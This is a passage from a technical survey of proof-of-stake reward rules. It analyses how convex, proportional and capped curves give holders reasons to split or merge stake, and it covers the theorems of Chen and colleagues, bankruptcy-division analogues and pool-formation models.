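The left side is what a unit of stake earns in the large node, and the right side is what it earns in a small one. The network can't detect who owns the small nodes, so independent holders with that much stake also earn the lower rate.

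*SPARC* (2025) proposes sorting nodes into reward tiers by stake. It aims to give nodes with little stake disproportionately large rewards, but one of its remedies for splitting is to use narrow tiers with steeply rising rewards, which amount to a stepped convex curve and so favor nodes with more stake. It also suggests diminishing returns, which would encourage splitting if applied to each node's stake.

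Squares also deter splitting least where one holder is most dominant. If a holder collects a fraction $p$ of the pot with one node, halving that node's stake and opening a second leaves a fraction $p/(2-p)$. The relative loss is

$$\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

With an exponent of 2, a holder who collects 1% of the rewards loses nearly half its income by splitting in two. A holder who collects 96% loses only about 3.5%, because it has most of the total weight, and splitting shrinks that total almost as much as it shrinks the holder's own weight. Gauntlet, a system that pays for AI training, also uses an exponent of 2, though the effect of any exponent depends on how unequal the participants are.

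### Flat benefits bring splitting back

Convexity protects against splitting only if every benefit of holding a node follows the curve. A node may also bring a base payment, a vote or an equal chance of a committee seat, regardless of its stake. In the extreme case, every node receives the same reward. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give an example in which a pot of 10 is divided equally among all identities, each identity costs 0.1, and all but one of the participants have three identities between them. The remaining participant nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Extending their calculation shows that 14 identities are best, netting about 6.8.

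Now combine a flat benefit with a convex curve. Suppose each node earns $A s^g$, with $g$ above 1, plus a flat benefit worth $b$ after running costs. To keep the calculation simple, the network pays these amounts directly instead of dividing a fixed pot. One node brings $A s^g + b$, and two equal nodes bring

$$2A\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^g + 2b = 2^{1-g} A s^g + 2b.$$

The holder does better with one node than with two halves only if

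$$A s^g \left(1 - 2^{1-g}\right) > b.$$

The left side grows with stake, so the curve deters large holders, but not small ones, from splitting their stake evenly between two nodes. With $A = 1$, $g = 2$ and $b = 50$, splitting is unprofitable above 10 units of stake. A holder with 8 units earns 114 from one node and 132 from two, while a holder with 40 units earns 1,650 from one node and 900 from two.

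A holder can also split stake across more than two nodes. With $K$ equal nodes, the total reward is $K^{1-g} A s^g + bK$. As $K$ grows, the convex part shrinks towards zero while the flat part keeps growing, so without a minimum node size, enough nodes will always earn more than one. Even with a minimum of 1 unit, the holder with 40 units, who would lose heavily by running two nodes, can run forty and earn 2,040, compared with 1,650 from one.

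In this example, a holder always earns the most by running either one node or as many as the minimum stake allows. A holder with $s$ units earns $s^2 + 50$ from one node and $51s$ from nodes of 1 unit each, so only holders with more than 50 units earn more from a single node. Raising the minimum to 2 units lowers that threshold to 25 but excludes anyone with less than 2. Adding a base payment to help small operators therefore gives holders with modest stakes the strongest incentive to split.

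### Curves that stop at a cap

A cap on a node's weight can make splitting profitable. Suppose a node with stake $s$ has weight $s^2$ up to 10 units of stake, and its weight stays at 100 above that. A holder with 10 units or less does best with one node because the curve is convex in that range. A holder with 15 units gets a weight of 100 with one node but 125 with nodes of 10 and 5.

The holder with 40 units earns the most by filling four nodes. In the network with sixty small holders, this raises its share of the pot from 62.5% to 87%. The convex part of the curve still deters this holder from putting fewer than 10 units in a node, but the holder no longer has any reason to run only one node.

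### FairWave

*FairWave* (Mujaddiq, 2026) is a proof-of-stake network design, so far tested only in simulation. One set of weights determines each node's chance of leading a round, in which the leader's message anchors the next part of the shared record, and another divides the rewards. Mujaddiq tries to use a convex curve for the leadership weights, where splitting would threaten control of the network, and a flatter one for the reward weights, where the aim is to spread income.

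A node can have between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens of stake. Let $x$ be a node's stake as a fraction of that maximum. Its selection weight is

$$x\left(0.2\sqrt{x} + 0.25\,U + 0.15\,L\right),$$

where $U$ and $L$ are scores between 0 and 1 for uptime and speed. For a node with perfect scores, this becomes $0.2x^{3/2} + 0.4x$, a convex term plus a proportional one. If a holder divides $x$ equally among $K$ perfect nodes, the power formula applies to the first term with $g = 1.5$, and the second stays the same. The combined weight, relative to that of one node, is

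$$\frac{0.2\,x^{3/2}/\sqrt{K} + 0.4x}{0.2\,x^{3/2} + 0.4x}.$$

This ratio is below 1 whenever $K$ is above 1, which is Mujaddiq's theorem on splitting. For a holder with a full-size node ($x = 1$) and $K = 100$, the ratio is $0.42/0.60 = 0.70$, which Mujaddiq describes as a 30% loss of selection share. The loss cannot exceed a third for any number of nodes, because two-thirds of the original weight comes from the proportional term.

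The stake limits rule out the hundred-way split in this example because each node would have 500 tokens, a tenth of the required minimum. A holder with 50,000 tokens can run at most ten nodes, which would reduce their selection weight by about 23%. Someone with 500,000 tokens has to run at least ten nodes to use all their stake, and loses nothing by filling exactly ten. The theorem covers only holders whose entire stake fits in one node, so FairWave, like any convex curve with a cap, doesn't penalize larger holders for splitting their stake across full nodes.

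Mujaddiq also compares FairWave with the square-root rule and a logarithmic rule, both of which Motepalli and Jacobsen had proposed. On data from ten networks, those rules improved measures of decentralisation by an average of 51% and 132%, but the calculation kept the existing nodes fixed and so assumed that nobody would respond by splitting. Mujaddiq's comparison shows how strong that response could be. The figures below give the selection power of several nodes relative to one, for a holder with $x = 0.1$:

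| Rule | 2 nodes | 10 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square root | 1.41 | 3.08 | 8.97 |
| Logarithm | 1.81 | 6.55 | 25.32 |
| FairWave, earlier formula | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| FairWave, current formula | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Mujaddiq's FairWave figures use an earlier formula that included reputation, but the last row uses the current one. The comparison is useful for seeing the shapes of the curves, but a holder with $x = 0.1$ couldn't split in FairWave because they have exactly the minimum of 5,000 tokens.

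The larger problem is that most of a node's reward weight doesn't depend on its stake. A node with perfect scores and a full reputation has a reward weight of $0.2\sqrt{x} + 0.8$, and the 0.8 is the same at any stake. A minimum-size node with 5,000 tokens therefore has 86% of the reward weight of a full-size node with 50,000, and ten minimum-size nodes have about 8.6 times the weight of one full-size node with the same total stake. Reputation supplies half of the fixed 0.8 and takes time to build, but even with no reputation the ten nodes would have about 4.6 times that node's weight.

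Mujaddiq acknowledges that the reward weights alone encourage splitting, but argues that the selection rule still deters it because a node's actual reward depends on how often the network selects it. However, the paper's pseudocode divides each reward among *all* nodes in proportion to their reward weights, whether or not they led the round. A holder with one full-size node could then split it and earn several times as much, while losing 23% of its selection weight.

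This also affects Mujaddiq's results on concentration. In a simulation of 50,000 reward periods in which holders reinvested their rewards, a standard index of concentration rose by 195% under the squares rule, did not change under the proportional rule and fell by 48% under FairWave. The simulation used the same fifty nodes throughout, so the fall under FairWave depends on large holders not splitting their stake, even though splitting would earn them more.

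## Why a rule that stops both splitting and merging must be proportional

A convex curve deters splitting by paying large nodes more per unit of stake, and that premium is also a reason to merge. In the network with one holder of 40 units and sixty holders of 1 unit each, the small holders together collect only about 4% of the pot under the squares rule. If they put all their stake in a single node of 60 units, its weight is 3,600 against the large holder's 1,600, and it collects

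$$\frac{3600}{3600 + 1600} \approx 69\%.$$

Each small holder's income rises about nineteenfold, from 0.06% of the pot to 1.15%. The large holder's share falls from 96% to 31%, less than it would get under the proportional rule. Even if only two small holders merge, they roughly double their income.

Under the square-root rule, the small holders lose by merging:

| Rule | Sixty small holders apart | Merged in one node |
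|---|---|---|
| Squares | 4% | 69% |
| Proportional | 60% | 60% |
| Square roots | 90% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues proved that, under a few basic conditions, every rule other than the proportional one gives some holder a reason to split or some group a reason to merge.

### The conditions

The theorem covers far more than reward curves. A rule here is any function that takes the list of all the nodes' stakes and returns each node's share of the pot. A node's share can depend on the whole list in any way, including on how many other nodes there are or how unequal they are. Three of the conditions concern basic fairness and solvency:

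- **Non-negativity:** no node has to pay in.
- **Symmetry:** a node's share depends on the stakes and not on anyone's name. A rule that gives the whole pot to the node with the alphabetically first key fails this.
- **Budget balance:** in the strong form, the shares add up to exactly the whole pot. In the weak form they add up to no more than the pot, so the network may keep some of it back.

The remaining two are splitting-proofness and merging-proofness. Chen and colleagues use three versions of merging-proofness, which differ in how the members of a merged node share its reward and in what counts as a successful merger:

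- **Arbitrary sharing:** a merged node never earns more than its members earned in total. If it did, they could find some division of the surplus that suited everyone.
- **Strong, with proportional sharing:** members must share the reward in proportion to their stake, as many Bitcoin mining pools do. Whenever one member gains from a merger, another loses.
- **Weak, with proportional sharing:** a merger never makes every member strictly better off.

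Suppose two nodes with 3 units and 1 unit earn 24 and 6 tokens apart, for a total of 30. The table shows which versions a rule breaks if it pays their merged node a little more than that:

| Merged node earns | Member with 3 units gets | Member with 1 unit gets | Versions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 23.25 | 7.75 | Arbitrary sharing |
| 32 | 24 | 8 | Arbitrary sharing, strong |
| 33 | 24.75 | 8.25 | All three |

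At 31, the larger member would refuse to merge under proportional sharing. At 32 it has no reason to refuse, and at 33 both members want to merge.

Chen and colleagues' first theorem is that only the proportional rule satisfies symmetry, strong budget balance, splitting-proofness and weak merging-proofness. Requiring only the weakest of the three versions of merging-proofness makes the theorem stronger, because a rule that fails that version fails the other two as well. The proportional rule meets every condition in its strongest form. Rules that pay in proportion to the square or the square root of stake are also symmetric and pay out the whole pot, but each fails another condition. The square rule isn't even weakly merging-proof, since all sixty small holders in the example gain by merging. The square-root rule satisfies the arbitrary-sharing version of merging-proofness, the most demanding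 of the three, but isn't splitting-proof.

### The proof

The proof works by breaking large nodes into nodes of one unit each, because symmetry and budget balance already determine each node's reward when all nodes are identical.

In a network of 100 nodes with 1 unit each, symmetry requires equal shares and budget balance requires the shares to add up to the whole pot, so each node receives 1%. Replacing forty of these nodes with a single node of 40 units gives the network from the example, where we need to find the share $p$ that the large node can receive.

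- If $p$ is more than 40%, go back to the 100 identical nodes and suppose forty separate holders run forty of them. By merging and sharing equally, each would get $p/40$, which is more than 1%. They would all gain, so the rule fails weak merging-proofness.
- If $p$ is less than 40%, the large holder can split into forty nodes of 1 unit and collect 40%. The rule fails splitting-proofness.

So $p$ is exactly 40%, and symmetry divides the remaining 60% equally among the small nodes.

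The next step adds a second large node, so that the network has one node of 40 units, one of 10 units and fifty of 1 unit. Splitting the 10-unit node gives the previous network, where each small node receives 1%, so the same two arguments give the 10-unit node exactly 10%. Splitting the 40-unit node instead leaves one large node and ninety small ones. The first step also covers that network, so the 40-unit node receives 40%. The proof continues by induction on the number of nodes with more than one unit. In a network with total stake $T$, a node with stake $s_i$ always receives $s_i/T$.

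The proof is shorter for rules that share the pot by a weight curve $f$. The last section showed that splitting-proofness requires $f(a+b) \geq f(a) + f(b)$. Merging-proofness with arbitrary sharing requires the reverse inequality, so $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$. On whole numbers of units, this makes $f$ a straight line through the origin. Chen and colleagues' proof also excludes rules that have no weight curve.

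The second bullet point doesn't use merging-proofness, so every symmetric, splitting-proof rule that pays out the whole pot must give the holder of 40 units at least 40%, whether or not the rule is based on a curve. Mujaddiq describes a trilemma between resisting splitting, treating small holders fairly and preventing wealth from concentrating, and argues that none of the earlier proposals deals with all three. If fairness means giving those sixty small holders more than 60% of the pot, no splitting-proof rule can do it.

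The first bullet point uses merging-proofness only for holders with identical stakes. Calleja et al. (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, later showed that this is likewise enough when dividing a bankrupt firm's assets. If all claims are positive rational numbers, a rule that prevents both splitting into identical claims and merging identical claims must be proportional. To cover every positive claim, they add the condition that a larger claim never receives less, or alternatively that small changes in claims never cause jumps in the awards.

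### From computing power to stake

Chen and colleagues' argument applies to stake as well as to miners' computing power because the proof does not depend on what the numbers measure. The proof assumes whole numbers, and stake can be counted in whole multiples of a token's smallest unit. It also works for fractions. If a network has a minimum node size, the same argument applies, with that minimum as the unit, to nodes whose stake is a whole multiple of it.

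A non-proportional rule is easier to use with stake than with computing power. A proof-of-stake network has every node's stake on record and can apply any formula to it. Bitcoin can't measure computing power directly. It rewards the first miner to solve a puzzle, and a miner's chance of being first is proportional to their computing power, so the proportional rule follows automatically.

Chen and colleagues describe how a proof-of-work network could use other rules. Miners would also submit solutions to an easier version of the puzzle, which they would find many times as often. The network would estimate each miner's computing power from the number of easy solutions they submit, and could then apply squares, square roots or any other continuous rule to the estimates. More easy solutions make the estimates more accurate, but the designer would have to stop miners from gaining by delaying their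 submissions.

### Keeping back part of the pot

Weak budget balance lets the network pay out less than the full pot. Chen and colleagues' second theorem asks for symmetry, weak budget balance, splitting-proofness and the strong version of merging-proofness under proportional sharing. The rules that meet these conditions all have the form

$$x_i = c(T) \cdot \frac{s_i}{T},$$

where $x_i$ is node $i$'s share of the pot and $c(T)$ is the fraction that the network pays out when total stake is $T$. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as total stake grows. If it fell between 100 and 101 units, a sole holder with 101 units would earn more by staking only 100.

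The network can therefore set the total reward, but it must still divide that total in proportion to stake. For example, it could withhold half the total until enough people have staked. It can't withhold rewards only from large holders, because every unit of stake earns the same under the formula.

The weak version of merging-proofness allows other rules, but the example Chen and colleagues give is hardly attractive. It divides the pot proportionally unless one node has more than half of the total stake. In that case, that node still receives its proportional share and everyone else receives nothing. With one node of 60 units and forty nodes of 1 unit each, the large node gets 60% of the pot and the network keeps the other 40%.

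If all 41 holders merged, the joint node would have all the stake and collect the whole pot. If they shared the pot in proportion to their stakes, the large holder would get 60% as before, while each small holder would go from nothing to 1%. The weak version allows this rule because the large holder gains nothing from the merger. The strong version excludes it because some members gain and none loses.

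### Risk and the block lottery

So far, we have assumed that holders care only about their average reward. Bitcoin pays each block's whole reward to one winner, so a small miner may wait years for a first win. Joining a pool gives the miner smaller, more frequent payments with the same average.

Economists describe a dislike of risk with a strictly concave utility function $U$, under which each additional token is worth less to its owner than the one before. Someone with such a function might refuse a coin toss that would either double their fortune or cut it by 30%. In their third theorem, Chen and colleagues state that if all participants share such a function and each block has at most one winner, no rule that ever pays anything, including the proportional rule, can be symmetric, weakly budget-balanced, splitting-proof and weakly merging-proof all at once.

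The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a node wins with probability $x$, and replace it with two equal halves. By symmetry, each half wins with some probability $q$, and splitting-proofness requires $2q \leq x$. Now suppose that the halves belong to separate holders. Alone, each has an expected utility of $q\,U(1)$, where 1 stands for the whole block reward and $U(0) = 0$. If they merge and share equally, each gets half the reward with probability $x$, which is worth

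$$x\,U(\tfrac{1}{2}) \geq 2q\,U(\tfrac{1}{2}) > q\,U(1).$$

The last step holds because a risk-averse person values half the reward at more than half the value of the whole. Both holders gain by merging, so the rule isn't merging-proof.

For example, take $U(r) = \sqrt{r}$ and two holders who each win 1% of blocks under the proportional rule. Alone, each has an expected utility of 0.01. If they merge, they win 2% of blocks and each receives half the reward, for an expected utility of $0.02 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.0141$. That is 41% more, although neither earns more tokens on average. To make them indifferent to merging, the network would have to cut the merged node's chance of winning from 2% to about 1.41%. But then a single holder with as much stake as the merged node would win 41% more often by splitting it between two nodes.

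Leshno and Strack (2020) reached the same two conclusions from similar axioms, which require that miners be anonymous and have no incentive to consolidate or to take on fake identities. Any protocol that satisfies all three axioms must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin. According to their 2019 working paper, if miners are risk-averse, no protocol can meet these requirements without giving miners a strict incentive to merge.

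Mining pools fit this prediction. *On reward sharing in blockchain mining pools* (Can, Hougaard and Pourpouneh, 2022) reports that the ten largest pools supplied almost 90% of Bitcoin's computing power in 2021. Chen and colleagues treat the popularity of pools as strong evidence that most miners are risk-averse, but acknowledge that miners may also join to avoid the cost of running a full node.

If each holder receives a fixed fraction of every block reward, such as 1% for 1% of the stake, a pool has no uncertainty to reduce. Holders prefer more tokens to fewer whatever their utility function, so the first theorem applies again, and Chen and colleagues state as a corollary that only the proportional rule stops both splitting and merging. The network can still choose a leader at random to write each block, as long as the reward doesn't depend on who is chosen. In Bitcoin, whoever writes the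 block also gets the reward. The protocol with easier puzzles would separate the two by doing inside the network what a mining pool does outside it. A proof-of-stake network can separate them more easily because it already has a record of each node's stake.

This removes only the reason to merge that comes from uncertain rewards. A holder who finds it too expensive or too difficult to run a node still has a reason to join a pool.

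Chen and colleagues also consider people who like risk. The proportional lottery then meets all the conditions, including merging-proofness with arbitrary sharing, because such people prefer a small chance of the whole reward to a larger chance of part of it.

### Creditors who split and merge

Economists had proved much the same theorem decades earlier about dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. The firm owes more than it is worth, so a division rule is used to calculate each creditor's share from their claims. Like holders of stake, creditors can manipulate such a rule by splitting or merging. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, mentions banks that transfer parts of a claim to their subsidiaries and married couples who present themselves as a single creditor.

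Some well-known rules are open to both kinds of manipulation. Under the Talmudic rule, if the firm is worth less than half of what it owes, all creditors receive the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. If it is worth more than half, they all lose the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half of their claim. De Frutos works through an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400:

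- If the firm is worth 400, the largest creditor receives 125. By splitting the claim into two claims of 200, this creditor receives 175.
- If the firm is worth 700, the two smallest creditors receive about 167 between them. By merging, they receive 200.

De Frutos proved that the proportional rule is the only one that creditors can't manipulate by either splitting or merging claims. The main step, which resembles the one Chen and colleagues used twenty years later, is to divide the claims into many small equal ones, which must all receive the same amount. When a claim isn't an exact fraction of the total, De Frutos places it between two fractions that can be arbitrarily close together, which leaves only the proportional share.

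De Frutos doesn't need to assume symmetry, because it follows from the other requirements. Suppose a rule gives the entire estate to the lowest-numbered creditor. Creditor 3 can then register part of its own claim under creditor 1's name and collect everything. A rule that favours certain names rewards anyone who can adopt them, which is especially easy in a network where new keys are free to create.

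O'Neill first characterised the proportional rule in this way in 1982, using several additional conditions, most of which later proved unnecessary. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) traces this history and weakens the requirements further, showing that it is enough to rule out merging two claims into one and splitting one claim into two, as long as the rule divides the whole estate and awards nobody a negative amount. A designer who needs to prevent only these small manipulations is therefore still limited to the proportional rule.

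### Why new identities matter

The economist Hervé Moulin studied a milder kind of manipulation, in which a group moves claims among its members but the number of claimants stays the same. With a fixed list of at least three claimants, more rules can resist this. If the rule also has to meet some conditions on fairness and scaling, Ju and colleagues show that the possible rules are exactly the mixtures of equal and proportional division:

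$$x_i = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \frac{s_i}{T},$$

where $n$ is the number of claimants and $\alpha$ is any fraction from 0 to 1.

This rule pays each participant a base payment plus an amount proportional to its stake. If the list of participants is fixed, moving stake between them gains nothing, because it changes neither the number of base payments nor the total proportional pay. In an open network, a holder can gain by splitting its stake, because each new node collects another base payment. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the holder of 40 units in the running example receives about 21% of the pot from one node. If it splits into forty nodes, it receives 40%, because it now collects forty of the hundred base payments.

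Ju and colleagues make the connection exact. For three or more potential claimants, a rule is immune to both splitting and merging if and only if it meets three requirements:

- No group can change its total award by moving claims among its members.
- A claimant with a claim of zero receives nothing.
- Adding or removing such a claimant doesn't affect anyone else.

Moving claims within a group is equivalent to merging them and then splitting them differently, so a rule that resists merging and splitting also resists such moves. The last two requirements exclude base payments. A network that could verify its list of owners wouldn't need those requirements, and could pay each owner a base amount without encouraging anyone to split.

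Ju and colleagues also consider claims made up of several kinds of asset. A rule that resists both splitting and merging must then set aside part of the pot for each kind and divide that part in proportion to holdings of that asset. The size of each part may depend only on the pot and the total amount of each asset. For example, a network that accepts two tokens as stake could assign 70% of its rewards to one token and 30% to the other. It couldn't pay extra to nodes that hold both in balance, because holders of different tokens would then merge.

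### Convex and concave rules for creditors

De Frutos also studied rules that resist only one kind of manipulation. In the family studied, each creditor's award depends on their own claim and on one number that is the same for everybody. These rules are continuous, symmetric and consistent. Consistency means that if some creditors take their awards and leave, applying the rule again to the rest of the estate gives the remaining creditors the same awards as before. Such a rule is splitting-proof exactly when the award is a convex function of the claim, and merging-proof exactly when it is concave.

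Two simple rules show the difference:

- **Equal awards:** everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim. The award rises with the claim and then stays flat, as under a cap. This is concave, so merging never helps and splitting can.
- **Equal losses:** everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than their claim. The award is zero for small claims and then rises one for one. This is convex, and a creditor who splits a claim may bear the loss twice.

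The equivalence is stronger than the result for reward curves, where a splitting-proof curve need not be convex. It doesn't apply directly to those curves, because it assumes that a creditor can't receive more than they are owed. De Frutos notes that this limit excludes awards proportional to the square of the claim from the family. Stake isn't a debt, so a node's reward has no such limit.

De Frutos also concludes that, among consistent rules that prevent splitting, the proportional rule is the best for small creditors. These rules range from proportional division to equal losses, which favours large claims. Consistent rules that prevent merging range from proportional division to equal awards, which favours small claims.

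### Proportional pay without identities

Mining pools must also divide a reward among participants. A miner shows how much work they have done by submitting solutions to an easier puzzle than the network's, each of which counts as one share. When a share also solves the network's puzzle, the pool collects the block reward and divides it. Can and colleagues do not consider splitting or merging, but they assign rewards to shares regardless of which miner submitted them, as pools do in practice. Submitting the same shares at the same times under two names therefore does not change a miner's total reward.

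Their conditions concern fairness between shares. Suppose a pool has a reward of 100 to divide among ten shares, but then needs an eleventh share before it finds a solution. One condition requires the rewards of the first ten shares to change by the same amount, and another requires them to change by the same ratio. Under proportional division, each of these rewards falls from 10 to about 9.09, which satisfies both. Combined with some basic requirements, the two conditions allow a class of schemes slightly wider than proportional division. If every share must also earn a positive amount, only proportional division remains.

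Leshno and Strack, as well as Chen and colleagues, derive proportional pay from what participants could gain by manipulating their identities. Can and colleagues derive it from fairness, in a setting where identities don't count. Their result is a separate reason to choose proportional pay, but it is little help in judging whether another rule would deter splitting.

### When holders choose how much to stake

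All these results compare ways of arranging a fixed amount of stake or claims. But a holder also decides how much to stake, and might choose a different amount after splitting. Garimidi and colleagues analyse this choice as a Tullock contest with an exponent of 1, so each participant's chance of winning equals their share of the total investment. In proof-of-stake, the investment is what the holder gives up by locking tokens instead of using them elsewhere, for example to buy government bonds.

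Suppose a holder invests $b$, the others invest $B$ in total, and the prize is worth $R$. The holder's expected profit is

$$R \cdot \frac{b}{b + B} - b.$$

If the holder divides $b$ among several nodes, their chances of winning add up to the same fraction and their costs add up to $b$. Profit depends only on the holder's total investment, so the best total is the same for any number of nodes. Garimidi and colleagues explain that the contest in effect sells the prize in small pieces at the same price per piece for everyone, so a holder gains nothing by buying under several names.

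Each extra unit of $b$ raises the fraction by less than the one before, so the formula has diminishing returns. On a concave reward curve, diminishing returns make splitting profitable. But here they depend on the holder's total investment, not the size of each node, so opening another node doesn't restore the higher returns on the first few units.

Proportional pay can still leave holders with unequal shares, because participants with lower costs invest more and those with high enough costs drop out. With two participants, the equilibrium is the point where neither can gain by changing their investment. Each one's share is then the other's cost divided by the sum of the two costs. If locking tokens costs one holder 3% a year and the other 4%, their shares are about 57% and 43%. With more participants, rewards can be quite concentrated. Garimidi and colleagues give an example from work on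 Bitcoin mining in which costs rise from 0.5 for the cheapest miner towards 1 for the others. However many miners there are, only seven take part, and the cheapest gets about 43% of the rewards.

Differences in skill have the same effect. Some nodes earn more from the blocks they produce, for instance by ordering trades to their own advantage. If at least ten nodes are 90% as good at this as the best one, no node holds more than about 17.5% of the stake in equilibrium. If one node is far better than the rest, it can hold much more.

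A Tullock contest spreads the prize among several participants, whereas an auction would award all of it to whoever values it most. Spreading the prize can reduce efficiency, but in equilibrium the participants' total value is always at least three-quarters of the maximum possible. Garimidi and colleagues consider that loss acceptable where a network wants many active participants. They leave open whether some other splitting-proof mechanism would spread participation better. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question, because it covers only rules that are also merging-proof, and a designer who tolerates mergers has many more rules to choose from.

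## What convex rewards do to pools and to the spread of stake

A convex rule meant to deter splitting also gives holders a reason to merge their stake. Delegation makes merging easy because small holders don't have to find each other or negotiate over the proceeds. Each can move their stake to whichever pool pays best, which under a convex rule tends to be the largest.

The examples so far have mostly kept everyone's stake fixed, but holders decide how much to lock up and can add their rewards to their stake. Both choices make convex rules concentrate stake further.

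### Why everyone ends up in one pool

In the model that Brünjes and colleagues use, a pool with a fraction $\sigma$ of the total stake earns $r(\sigma)$. Its operator recovers a fixed running cost $c$, and the members divide the rest in proportion to their stake. A member therefore earns

$$\frac{r(\sigma) - c}{\sigma}$$

per unit of stake. Brünjes and colleagues prove that if this ratio keeps rising until the pool has all the stake, no equilibrium has more than one pool. Suppose there were two pools. Members of the pool that pays less could move to the other, and their arrival would make it pay even more per unit. If both pools paid the same, anyone could gain by moving, for the same reason.

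Every convex curve that starts at zero meets this condition, because $r(\sigma)/\sigma$ never falls as a pool grows, while the cost per unit, $c/\sigma$, always does. The proportional rule also meets it if there is any fixed running cost, however small. With a pot of 1, each unit in a proportional pool earns $1 - c/\sigma$, which rises with size because a larger pool spreads that cost over more stake.

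The pull towards the larger pool is much stronger under a convex rule. Suppose two pools have 60 and 40 units of stake, the pot is 100 and each pool costs 1 to run:

| Rule | Pool of 60 pays per unit | Pool of 40 pays per unit | Advantage of the larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.9% |
| Squares | 1.137 | 0.744 | 53% |

Many delegators would not notice a 0.9% difference, or would accept it to stay with an operator they trust, but far fewer would ignore a difference of 53%.

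Brünjes and colleagues also find that under the proportional rule, if at least one holder's stake would earn more than it costs them to run a pool, all the stake is in one pool in every equilibrium. The operator need not be the holder with the lowest costs. A member with 1% of the stake bears only 1% of the pool's cost, so they would leave to run their own pool only if they could do it for less than 1% of the operator's cost.

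In simulations with 100 players, Brünjes and colleagues found that a single pool had all the stake after about 100 iterations. Stakes followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few players own much of the total, and running a pool cost between 0.1% and 0.2% of the pot. Players took turns in random order, each choosing whatever paid them best at that moment. The result was the same from all three starting points: everyone who could cover their costs ran a pool, nobody ran one, or ten pools of equal size shared all the stake.

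These simulated players move for any gain, however small, and operators in this version of the model charge only their cost, so they compete only on size and cost. Real delegators are slower and care about other things too, so the result is better evidence of which way proportional rewards push a network than of where it will end up. Under a convex rule, the same push is strong enough to matter even to fairly inattentive delegators.

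Brünjes and colleagues also consider the reverse case, in which a pool's reward depends only on its stake and keeps rising with it, but the net reward per unit of stake falls once the pool has covered its cost. Then for some combinations of stakes and costs, no equilibrium has fewer pools than players. To get a moderate number of pools, the net reward per unit therefore needs to rise until a pool reaches the desired size and then stop rising, which is why Brünjes and colleagues cap each pool's reward.

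### Sharing rewards inside a pool

A pool can also use a convex rule to divide its reward among its members. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of sharing the reward in a model where the network gives a pool a reward of 1 if its total stake reaches a threshold $h$, and nothing otherwise. The threshold represents a requirement like the 32 ETH that an Ethereum node needs.

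The model has some large holders, each with less than $h$, and an "ocean" of holders too small to matter individually. Each holder chooses one pool. Holders with more than $h$ could run their own nodes with exactly $h$ in each, so they would need a pool only for the remainder.

Kiayias and colleagues compare four ways to share a pool's reward:

- **Proportional:** members share in proportion to their stake.
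- **Shapley value:** imagine the members joining in random order. One of them brings the pool up to the threshold, and each member's share is the probability of being that one.
- **Squares:** members share in proportion to the square of their stake.
- **Square roots:** members share in proportion to the square root of their stake.

For example, if the threshold is 3 and a pool has one large holder with 2 units and small holders with 2 units in total, the Shapley value gives the large holder half the reward. The large holder brings the pool up to the threshold if at least 1 unit of small stake has already arrived, which happens half the time.

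Kiayias and colleagues measure how well stake spreads out by counting the pools that reach the threshold. The *price of stability* is the largest possible number of such pools divided by the number in the best equilibrium. It is 1 when an arrangement with the most pools possible is stable even if everyone acts selfishly, and 2 when the best stable arrangement has half that many.

Kiayias and colleagues use the best equilibrium because the worst one is uninformative. If everyone is in the same pool, nobody can reach the threshold alone, so nobody gains by leaving, however the pool shares its reward. A low price of stability shows that a good equilibrium would last, but not that holders would find it. They leave for future work how quickly holders would reach one.

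| Sharing rule | Price of stability | Conditions | Can splitting pay at the equilibria studied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | Any distribution of stake | Yes |
| Shapley value | 4/3, or as close as desired | Every large holder has more than $h/4$, and the ocean is large enough | No |
| Square roots | At most 2 | No ocean, only two sizes of holder, and enough small ones | Yes |
| Squares | At least $(h-1)/2$ in some networks | No ocean, one holder with $h-1$ units and the rest with 1 | Not analysed |

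The figure for the Shapley value is an upper limit that some networks reach. Without an ocean, the limit rises to 2, again when holders come in two sizes and there are enough small ones. For square roots, Kiayias and colleagues give an example that reaches 2, but with fewer small holders than their theorem requires.

Proportional sharing does best because a pool earns nothing extra for stake above the threshold. Crowded pools pay less per unit of stake, so holders tend to move to emptier ones. To prove that the price is 1, Kiayias and colleagues start with the most evenly balanced arrangement that has the maximum number of pools. If a holder could gain by moving, the pool they left would still have more stake than the pool they joined had before the move. The move would therefore produce a more balanced arrangement with just as many pools, which is impossible.

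Brünjes and colleagues also have pools share rewards proportionally, but they find only one pool in equilibrium. The results differ because in their model the network's reward to a pool keeps growing with the pool's size, whereas here it stops growing at the threshold.

The result fails with squared weights, even with the threshold in place. Suppose $h = 10$ and there is one large holder with 9 units and 82 small holders with 1 unit each. Nine pools are possible: one with the large holder and one small holder, and eight with ten or more small holders each. The small holder who joins the large one receives only 1/82 of the pool's reward, or about 1.2%, because the large holder has a weight of 81. In a pool with ten other small holders, that holder would receive 1/11, or about 9%.

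Small holders want to leave the large pool unless the alternative is a pool of at least 81. The best equilibrium therefore has two pools instead of nine, which gives a price of stability of 4.5. The price of stability grows without limit as the threshold rises. Kiayias and colleagues note that other exponents above 1 have similar effects.

### Splitting across several pools

In this model, a holder splits by using several names to divide their stake among existing pools. Proportional sharing can make this profitable, although it never rewards splitting when a network pays every unit of stake from the same pot.

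Kiayias and colleagues give an example that is easiest to follow with $h = 10$. Three large holders have 6 units each and four small holders have 1 unit each. The most pools that can form is two:

- Pool A contains two large holders, with 12 units in total.
- Pool B contains the third large holder and the four small ones, with 10 units in total.

Each member of pool A receives half its reward. Neither gains by moving all their stake to pool B, where they would receive 6/16, or about 38%. But suppose one of them moves a single unit. Both pools now have 11 units, so this holder receives

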